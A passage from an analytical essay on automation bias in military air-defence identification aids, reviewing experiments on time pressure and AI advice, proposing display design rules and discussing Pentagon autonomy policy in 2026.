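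Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, and conclude that people distrust good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. I doubt this figure. They say they limited the analysis to advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but the general-public sample contains 1,592 rounds, close to the 1,560 expected if every easier round with AI advice were included. The cadet sample contains 516, against an expected 524. If those rounds were all included, the analysis counts a cadet who was right from the start, and whom the AI agreed with, as having rejected correct advice.

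*AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, avoids this problem by counting only wrong decisions as over-reliance or under-reliance, so neither term applies to the cadet who was right all along. Over-reliance means deciding wrongly because of a wrong suggestion, and under-reliance means deciding wrongly after ignoring a right one.

The cadets' lower rate of over-reliance is more convincing, but military training is only one possible explanation for it. Cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public, and they took the test three years later, after chatbots had become common. The experiment also could not show whether cadets would miss something that the AI failed to report, which seems to have been part of the problem on the Gettysburg.

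### How a deadline changes reliance on AI

In the aircraft experiments, the harder rounds differed from the easier ones in both time and visibility, so they cannot isolate the effect of a deadline. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) varied only the time. The researchers asked 47 online workers to predict whether school students would pass or fail a class, with the AI's answer on the screen from the start. They told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate, then secretly reversed its answer in eight cases it had got right.

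Over-reliance, meaning how often participants accepted the reversed answers, fell from 52% when they had 10 seconds to 33% when they had 25.

The value of the extra time depends on how often the AI is wrong. With two possible answers:

accuracy = P(AI right) × P(person agrees | AI right) + P(AI wrong) × P(person disagrees | AI wrong)

Suppose people accept the AI's correct answers 90% of the time, whatever the deadline. If the AI is right in half of all cases, extending the deadline from 10 to 25 seconds raises people's accuracy from 69% to 78.5%. If the AI is right in 90% of cases, their accuracy rises only from 85.8% to 87.7%.

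Rastogi and colleagues proposed giving people more time when the AI's confidence is low and less when it is high. They tested this with 479 people, allowing 25 seconds for low-confidence answers and 10 for high-confidence ones. Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group, including people who worked without AI.

One reason may be that participants noticed the AI was often wrong in the long rounds and began to distrust it in the short ones too. Another is that the AI's confidence scores were poorly calibrated. Every "high-confidence" answer had a score of at least 75%, but only 70% of them were right. A scheme like this gives people the least time to catch mistakes in high-confidence answers.

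Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) found an apparently opposite result in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*. Their participants answered first, then saw the AI's suggestion, and were more likely to follow it when they had longer to make the final decision. The two results are consistent if a deadline makes people stay with whichever answer they had first, which was the AI's in the experiment by Rastogi and colleagues and the participants' own in this one.

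*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) compared both orders. Participants solved logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien. The AI gave the best answer 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one the other 20%. It always included a short reason. In the second experiment, half of the 316 participants saw a clock with a recommended time of 60 seconds per puzzle, and the others saw no clock. Accuracy here counts an inferior medicine as half correct, and over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong or inferior answers that participants also gave.

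| Help | Accuracy, no clock → clock | Over-reliance, no clock → clock | Seconds per puzzle, no clock → clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% → 51% | – | 86 → 44 |
| AI answer shown first | 77% → 74% | 41% → 59% | 76 → 41 |
| AI answer shown after the person's own | 79% → 76% | 36% → 44% | 79 → 55 |

AI help was most valuable under time pressure, when people without it did much worse. People who saw the AI's answer first copied far more of its errors than people who answered first, but the two groups were about equally accurate, perhaps because copying a mostly reliable AI also prevented some of people's own mistakes. In air defence, copying one wrong label can lead to an airliner being shot down, so equal average accuracy is not enough to show that displaying the AI's answer first is safe.

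In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people alternated between timed and untimed blocks. After their first timed block, they kept working fast even in the untimed ones. Patriot crews, drilled to react quickly, might likewise not have slowed down when they had time to spare.

More recent experiments with professionals point in the same direction, but the effects are smaller or less direct. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how far 28 participants moved their estimates towards an AI's when they assessed tissue images. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its answer), the average was 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it. At those averages, someone who had estimated 40% tumour cells when the AI's answer was 60% would end at 49.6% without time pressure and 50.8% with it.

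The same study found that people who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, while those who felt more confident with the AI's help relied on it more. An operator's confidence after seeing a label may therefore partly reflect the label.

Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, tested 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. Participants decided whether to launch drone strikes, with or without AI advice and with either 15 or 4 seconds per decision. They attacked in 96% of cases where an attack was clearly justified, 2% where it was clearly wrong and 60% where the choice was morally difficult. The researchers report no effect of the AI or the deadline on these choices.

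Participants felt less responsible when they had AI and when they had less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated their responsibility at 75 without AI and 69 with it, and at 73 when they had 15 seconds and 71 when they had 4. Salatino and colleagues take this as support for the idea that time pressure leads to over-reliance, but these ratings don't measure how often people follow wrong advice.

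They also describe two earlier studies that tested wrong advice. In Tatasciore and Loft's 2024 experiment, people assigned unmanned vehicles to missions and caught fewer of the automation's errors when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25. Rieger and Manzey (2022) gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to search X-rays of luggage. The shorter limit hurt performance with or without an aid, which suggests that some mistakes under a deadline are not caused by trust in machines.

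### Six ways to show one uncertain contact

A system could present the invented contact in several ways, and each leaves the operator with different work to do.

| Format | What the operator sees | What the operator still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Single label | Fighter | Decide whether to believe it |
| Percentage | Fighter, 84% | Know whether 84% is reliable for today's traffic |
| Verbal grade | Fighter, high confidence | Know what "high" means |
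| Prediction set | Fighter or airliner | Find evidence that separates the two |
| Explanation | Fighter, because it is fast and came from a military airfield | Read the reasons and check them |
| Advice after a first judgement | Nothing at first, then any of the above | Identify the aircraft without help |

Of the ways to present AI advice, showing it after people have made a first judgement best keeps its advantage under a deadline. Under time pressure, people in the puzzle experiment copied 44% of the AI's wrong or inferior answers when they had answered first, compared with 59% when they had not. But answering first took them 14 seconds more per puzzle. That is longer than the 10 seconds Hawley gives for the crew's decision in the Tornado case, and about a third of the time between detection and launch in the case of flight PS752.

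Answering first also carries a risk, because if the operator and the AI make the same mistake, the AI's answer looks like independent confirmation. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* describes a study by Rosenbacke in which doctors judged the risk that ear infections would return. Hardly any of them changed a wrong diagnosis after the AI agreed with it, and such cases made up two-thirds of all errors.

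One way around this is to show advice only when it differs from the person's answer. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, by Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, tested this approach alongside advice on request. I suspect that people would soon learn to read no message as agreement. They would then be unable to tell agreement from an equipment fault, and a missing IFF reply is ambiguous in the same way.

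Describing the AI's confidence in words helped in one situation, when its confidence was low and its answer was wrong. In the second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, participants who saw the AI's confidence labelled "low" or "high" were right in 43.8% of these cases, compared with 36% to 38% in the other groups with AI help and 61.8% among people without AI. The labels therefore undid only part of the harm done by showing a wrong answer. Participants who saw them had 25 seconds to decide, so the gain might not hold under a shorter limit.

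None of the deadline experiments described here tested a calibrated percentage for each case. Prediction sets have better evidence, but Cresswell and colleagues did not test them with a deadline. The sets seem likely to help less when time is very short, because a set of two or more identities leaves the final choice to the operator. Such a set could still be useful if an operator is about to fire and sees that "airliner" is still a possible identity.

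Long explanations look least promising. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared a bare prediction with three kinds of explanation written by a language model. The explanations changed how often people relied on the AI, but not the accuracy of their decisions or how well their confidence matched it. The gap between people's reliance on right and wrong predictions was largest when they saw no explanation.

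The most persuasive explanations also led to much slower answers. The researchers started timing only after the whole explanation had appeared, word by word, so the full delay was even longer. In the alien puzzles, by contrast, people could check the short reasons against the rules on the screen. For an aircraft, the closest equivalent might be the word "climbing" beside a height readout, so that an operator can check it at a glance.

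### From online volunteers to trained crews

Most of these participants worked alone, at home, on tasks they had just learned, and a wrong answer cost them at most a small bonus. The percentages therefore cannot be used to predict how often a missile crew would follow a wrong label. Even on the same pictures, the percentages for cadets and young civilians differed by a factor of about two.

Comparisons between conditions are more likely to carry over to air defence. Researchers randomly assigned people to the formats or randomly shuffled the time limits, so differences in skill or motivation should not explain the results. In several quite different tasks, people also relied more on an answer already on the screen when they had less time, which makes that finding more believable than any single result.

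The AI in these experiments was also wrong much more often than a navy would accept. In the first experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, it was wrong in about 42% of test cases, counting those where its answer was reversed. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varies. The experiments may therefore underestimate how readily a crew would accept a rare mistake from a system that had been right for months.

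In most of these experiments, extra time let people think harder about the same information, such as a still picture. An air defence crew that waits a few more seconds may also see an aircraft climb or turn on radar. The benefit of waiting could therefore be larger for a crew, but an attacker gets closer in the meantime.

The results partly agree with the military studies. Navy officers in the TADMUS trials said that the list of evidence helped when they had time to read it, which is consistent with the poor results for long explanations. The air-defence specialists whom Liebhaber and Feher studied kept their first idea of an aircraft's type, much as Cao's participants tended to keep their first answers.

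Information about reliability produced less consistent results. People made better decisions with soldiers' identification aids when Wang and colleagues told them how often "unknown" meant "enemy". The West Point cadets responded to a description of the system's testing, but the young civilians compared with them did not. A specific percentage may be easier to act on than a general statement that the system has been tested. The cadets were also better at the task, which may have helped them judge when they needed help.

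The pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's icing experiment benefited more clearly from a display of changing confidence than the online workers did from the labels "low" and "high". The online workers did not see a display like the pilots', so we cannot tell whether the format or the pilots' experience made the difference.

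## What the evidence suggests for the design of AI identification aids

In a fictional example, a learned classifier on a warship labels an approaching aircraft "hostile, 94%" during an attack. The aircraft is either an attacker or a friendly jet. The overseer, who must approve or stop the shot, has two minutes to decide, because the aircraft is 20 nautical miles away and closing at 6 miles a minute, and the ship's missiles stop being useful at 8 miles.

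The classifier started from a 20% chance of an attacker, or odds of 1 to 4, and multiplied those odds by three likelihood ratios, but the overseer sees only the result.

| Evidence | Ratio behind the 94% | What the label leaves out | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No friendly IFF reply | 10 | The ship's interrogator has been missing 30% of replies from friendly aircraft | 2.7 |
| A second ship also reports "hostile" | 3 | The second ship copied this ship's label | 1 |
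| A typed tag, "possible raider" | 2 | An operator typed it 11 minutes ago about another aircraft | 1 |
| A steady climb | Not used | Attackers climb like this half as often as friendly jets | 0.5 |
| Chance of an attacker | 94% | | 25% |

A missing reply is weaker evidence that a jet is hostile when the ship's equipment is faulty, because more friendly jets then seem silent. When the equipment works, 10% of friendly jets fail to reply. If the ship also misses 30% of the replies sent, 37% of friendly jets seem silent (1 − 0.9 × 0.7), so silence multiplies the odds that a jet is hostile by about 2.7 (1 ÷ 0.37) instead of 10 (1 ÷ 0.1).

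A redesigned display would show "unresolved, 25%" and the four items with their sources and ages. If a missed attack is four times as bad as a wrong shot, the threshold for firing is a 20% chance of attack, so a crew that had to decide immediately should still fire at 25%. But this crew has two minutes, and the overseer can see from the display what to check in that time.

| Time left | Distance | With the single label | With the redesigned display |
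|---|---|---|---|
| 120 seconds | 20 miles | Approve, refuse or wait, with nothing specific to check | Have the interrogator reset, ask the second ship what it saw for itself, and warn the aircraft by radio |
| 60 seconds | 14 miles | The same choice | Query the aircraft again, turn the ship and prepare a missile without releasing it |
| 20 seconds | 10 miles | Approve or refuse | Read one line with the estimate, the best contrary evidence and any fault, then apply the threshold that the commander set in advance |

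If the reset works, an aircraft that sends a valid encrypted reply is almost certainly friendly. If it sends no reply, the silence is again strong evidence, and the chance of an attacker rises to 56%. If the reset fails, the chance of an attacker stays at 25%, and a captain with a 20% threshold will fire at what is probably a friendly jet.

### Eight design rules and their support

In the table, "both" means that a real case and an experiment support the rule. In some rows, the experiment showed only that the problem exists, not that the proposed remedy works.

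| Rule | Finding behind it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Mark who or what supplied each item, and when | Officers on other ships trusted the "F-14" identification because the Vincennes had Aegis, but an operator had made it | Cases only |
| Show whether the ship's own IFF works | The Gettysburg's new watch did not know about the fault. People in Wang and colleagues' rifle experiment used an aid better when they knew how reliable "unknown" was | Both, but the experiment used fixed percentages, not a live fault signal |
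| Show climb or descent beside the label | A coordinator on the Vincennes reported a descent during a climb, and officers in the Navy's simulator made similar slips | Both for the problem. The Navy did not measure the effect of its climb arrow separately |
| Count reports with a common source once | In 2003 two Patriot batteries and their command centre made one another surer of a missile that was not there | Cases only, plus probability theory |
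| Keep the strongest contrary evidence visible | The Vincennes's officers did not act on the climb or the civilian code. Liebhaber and Feher's participants fitted awkward cues into their first guess | Both for the problem. The Navy tested its evidence list only as part of a larger display |
| Make typed labels expire | The "F-14" tag stayed after a new query had returned only a civilian code | Cases only |
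| Test settings against known traffic | The unit that shot down PS752 apparently had the wrong orientation | One case, which rests on Iran's account |
| Let uncertainty limit the permitted action | In 2003, by Hawley's account, Patriot launchers fired as soon as a crew made them ready | Cases only. A related experiment by Rastogi and colleagues found no gain |

A display could show the source of each identification, for example "F-14, typed by an operator at 06:50, from an IFF reply that the computer did not match to this track". But Link 16 passes on only the final identity, so a receiving ship could not show that line unless the message format changed as well as the display.

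A ship could check its IFF by regularly querying a friendly aircraft whose position it knows from another source, such as its own helicopter, and displaying the share of queries that succeeded. The check has to cover every step up to the captain's screen, because some of the Gettysburg's faults arose after a reply had reached the ship, and a test of the receiver alone would have missed them.

A computer can remove copied reports if each report lists the original observations behind it. That would catch the second ship's copied label in the example. It would probably not have caught the ghost track of 2003, because each Patriot radar had made its own measurement. To prevent that error, engineers would have had to know that neighbouring radars could produce the same false missile, and program the computer to allow for it.

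Evidence against a hostile label also needs care, because an opponent can fake it. In his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense investigation, Admiral Crowe pointed out that an attacker might choose to fly in an airline corridor. He also wrote that flight 655, at 9 miles and about 13,000 feet, was still low enough to have attacked the ship. The word "climbing" beside the label should therefore make an attack seem less likely without ruling it out.

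Typed hostile labels could lapse after a few minutes unless someone renews them and gives a reason. No other label should expire automatically. The Gettysburg reportedly had orders to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly", and under such an order a friendly crew could be killed if their aircraft's "friend" label expired to "unknown" unnoticed. An ageing friendly label should prompt a new query while the aircraft is still treated as friendly.

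A unit with a data connection can easily check its settings against known traffic. If civil controllers have three airliners at bearings of 20, 95 and 143 degrees, and the unit's screen shows them at 127, 202 and 250, the difference is 107 degrees each time, so the orientation setting is wrong. A unit without a connection could compare its first few tracks with published departure routes, which is less precise but would reveal an error of that size.

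The rule on permitted actions is the most ambitious. While an aircraft's identity is unresolved, the system might let the crew warn it and prepare a missile, but disable automatic firing and require a second person to approve any launch. The crew would still need an override for self-defence. The rule works only if the system's confidence falls when it is likely to be wrong. If a classifier confidently mistook a Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, the rule would permit firing. Poor calibration is one likely reason Rastogi and colleagues found no benefit from giving people more time on low-confidence answers.

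Studies outside the military support only a small part of this list. Pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's study did better with a continually updated display of an aid's confidence. This is close to showing a trend, but in the aid's confidence rather than an aircraft's height. The other remedies might work equally well in a hospital or a power station, but the experiments with civilians did not test them.

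### Ways to gain time

The Vincennes had been tracking the airliner for more than seven minutes when it fired, but its captain had known about the aircraft for only about half that time. At 6 miles a minute, an alert that comes 10 miles earlier gives a crew another 100 seconds. Alerting at a greater distance also produces more alerts, because doubling the distance quadruples the area covered and, if traffic is equally dense everywhere, the number of aircraft in it. It would make sense to send early alerts to the operator who checks identities, and to interrupt the captain only if that check leaves doubt.

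Crews can also use the time for reversible steps. They can turn the ship, repeat a warning and include the aircraft's transponder code, or illuminate the aircraft with a missile-control radar, as the Sides did. Whether a step is reversible depends on the system's mode. Readying a launcher is harmless in semi-automatic mode, but with Patriot in automatic mode it amounted to a decision to fire. A control marked "ready" should therefore show, before anyone uses it, whether a launch will follow.

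A second judgement is useful if the person who makes it has not seen the first. The wingman in the 1994 helicopter shootdown had already heard his leader say "Hinds". In the experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people copied fewer of the AI's errors when they answered before seeing its answer, but they took longer. A crew could avoid most of that delay by having two people work in parallel, one with the classifier's label and one with only the measurements. A wrong orientation or a missing IFF reply would still mislead both, because they share the radar and the IFF.

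TWZ reported that people on the Gettysburg ignored or did not hear the calls to cease fire. A hold-fire command would reach people more reliably if any member of the watch could give it at a console, and it then appeared on every firing console and blocked the next launch until someone with authority lifted it. Only case evidence supports this design.

Designers would have to decide whether such a command should hold fire on one track or stop all launches. Holding fire on one track lets the ship defend itself against everything else, but on the Gettysburg it would not have protected the second jet. Stopping all launches could have, at the risk of letting a real missile through. With only 40 to 92 seconds between the two shots, someone would have had to give the order almost at once.

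### Objections to a more cautious display

More information takes longer to read, which was a drawback of both the Navy's evidence list and long AI explanations. Crowe wrote that nobody can double-check every piece of data in the heat of battle, and that senior officers have to rely on their subordinates.

That is a good argument against asking the captain to do the checking, but a weaker one against having the computer do it and show a single line at 20 seconds. But an overseer who arrives late will see that line without having read the longer version, and may not understand why the estimate is so low.

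Caution can also lead to deaths, as in 1987, when the crew of the USS Stark held their fire and 37 sailors died. Some of the eight rules would help a crew tell attackers from friends, which would reduce both mistaken firings and missed attacks. Others, such as requiring a second person, mostly make firing harder and so let more attacks through.

Suppose that, over many deployments, a new display cuts wrong shots from five to one, but its delays let through an average of half an attack that the crew would otherwise have stopped. The display is worth having unless a missed attack is more than eight times as bad as a wrong shot. Nobody has good figures for the wrong shots prevented or the attacks let through, and a crew under missile attack would probably give missed attacks more weight than an airline passenger would.

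Operators may also learn to ignore warnings. The Gettysburg's Mode 5 equipment failed eleven times a day, and a fault light that came on that often might soon have become routine. The computer could instead automatically give less weight to a missing IFF reply during a fault, and alert the overseer only if the correction changes what the crew may do. The crew would get fewer alerts but would depend on the fault detector, which can also fail.

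### What a quick human approval adds

Hawley thought that a poorly trained Patriot crew had no good basis for intervening. If he was right, a person who approves a launch within seconds may do little more than delay it.

A rough calculation shows when human approval of an AI's labels is worth having. In the first experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, people rejected 48% of the AI's reversed answers when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. Suppose overseers of a weapon rejected wrong labels at the same rates, along with 10% of correct ones, and that 90 out of 100 "hostile" labels were correct. With 10 seconds per label, they would prevent 4.8 wrong shots but block 9 justified ones, so their approval would be worth having only if a wrong shot were at least 1.9 times as bad as a missed attack. With 25 seconds, they would prevent 6.7 wrong shots, and the threshold would fall to 1.3.

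If only half of the labels are correct, overseers with 10 seconds to decide would prevent 24 wrong shots and block 5 justified ones. Hurried human approval is therefore most valuable when the classifier is poor. In 2003 Patriot crews must have dismissed nearly all of the hundreds of false missile tracks that Riggs described, so human approval was useful in that war even though the crews also shot down two jets.

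American policy does not require last-second human approval. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this means people take part in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not that they must control it manually. A commander who decides in the morning that a battery may fire automatically at ballistic missiles has exercised judgement in this sense.

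This has some merit, because the commander has hours to think and the operator has seconds. But an early judgement can go out of date. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of a drone swarm that sets out to attack a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. It is then unclear whether the original approval still covers each tank. Permission to fire at unidentified aircraft can become outdated in the same way when friendly jets stay airborne longer than planned, as they did on the night of the Gettysburg shootdown.

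### More automation or less

The Vincennes is the strongest case for more automation, because Aegis had the correct height and the civilian code throughout, and people introduced the errors. A computer also isn't impaired by nine hours on duty or by fear, and it can combine ten weak cues in the same way every time. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the U.S. government argued that automatic identification and engagement can make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. If dozens of missiles arrive together, people cannot consider each one.

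In the two Patriot shootdowns, however, the computer supplied the wrong identity. An automated system can also repeat the same mistake on many ships, while one officer's misreading affects only one. The Gettysburg's IFF fault existed across the fleet. Breaking Defense reported that even after the repairs, a Navy official would not say "with full confidence" that the Navy had addressed everything that could happen. A classifier also cannot allow for a change of plan that nobody has entered into it.

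An enemy may exploit these weaknesses. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and Marine veteran, warned that adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause incidents that would end American forces' access to allied bases or airspace, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

The cases give good reasons to automate checks, such as comparing heights over time, testing the interrogator and tracing copied reports, but much weaker reasons to automate the final label. An automatic check that can only stop a launch, like the last Mode 5 query on the Gettysburg, is a reasonable compromise when many friendly aircraft are flying. But its errors let attackers through, so it is much better to base it on a cue that is hard to fake, such as an encrypted reply, than on a classifier's guess that an aircraft looks civilian.

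### American rules and systems in 2026

The provisions below come from the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), and a newer version may since have replaced some of them. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. A week later, Gallego (2026) wrote to the Defense Secretary to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced human judgement. *Trump's AI mandate*, a Washington Examiner commentary from the week of the deadline, still described the update as forthcoming.

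The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. AI may find, identify and prioritise those targets, and time the shot. A "specific group" could be a particular flight of enemy aircraft but not a general class. If a crew lets the system fire at anything it labels a missile, the weapon is therefore autonomous, or "operator-supervised" if the crew can still intervene.

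US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 normally requires three senior officials to approve a new autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. Most air defence is exempt, because the directive excludes semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised ones that defend crewed ships or bases against equipment such as missiles when attacks are very fast or numerous. The exemption depends on intended use, so a weapon meant to intercept missiles stays exempt even if it might mistake a jet for one.

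Exempt systems must still meet the directive's design and testing rules, some of which match the lessons of the shootdowns. The interface must clearly show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. The tactical director in 2003 apparently did not know this. The interface must also give "transparent feedback on system status", which would seem to include showing that an interrogator is faulty. The people concerned must be able to inspect the data sources. The directive has no rule on displaying trends, the age of a label or uncertainty about a target's identity.

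If a weapon cannot finish an engagement within the time, area and other limits that the commander intended, it must stop or request input from the operator. Extending this rule to cases where the target's identity is in doubt would be a fairly small change.

The Pentagon directive requires testers to try each system in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. They must look for unexpected behaviour and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram an AI with new data. After fielding, the armed services must watch for changes in the environment that call for new tests. In 2003 that could have meant retesting Patriot for a war with thousands of friendly flights and few missiles. The directive sets no maximum error rate and leaves officials to establish minimum standards. It also addresses excessive caution, stating that reducing failures does not mean "never engaging targets".

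It is much harder to establish which AI aids crews use. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to specific weapons. It also quotes Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, on decades of autonomy in Aegis destroyers and in Phalanx, a close-range defence system. The automatic identification functions in Aegis and Patriot remain the best-documented aids in air defence, and they predate today's learned models.

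The Congressional Research Service (2026) wrote in April that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier AI model within autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had refused to allow that use because he thought such models "simply not reliable enough". Some weapons do use smaller, specialised models. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets by themselves, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. These are strike drones, so their record would be weak evidence of how an identification aid performs among airliners and returning jets.

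The directive covers weapon systems, not all military software. A headquarters program that labels tracks and sends the labels to ships might fall outside it, even if crews rely on those labels when they fire. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The 2026 defence act already requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses, as the Institute for Law & AI notes. A useful assessment of an identification aid would have to report how often its "hostile" labels are right in the traffic that a crew will face.
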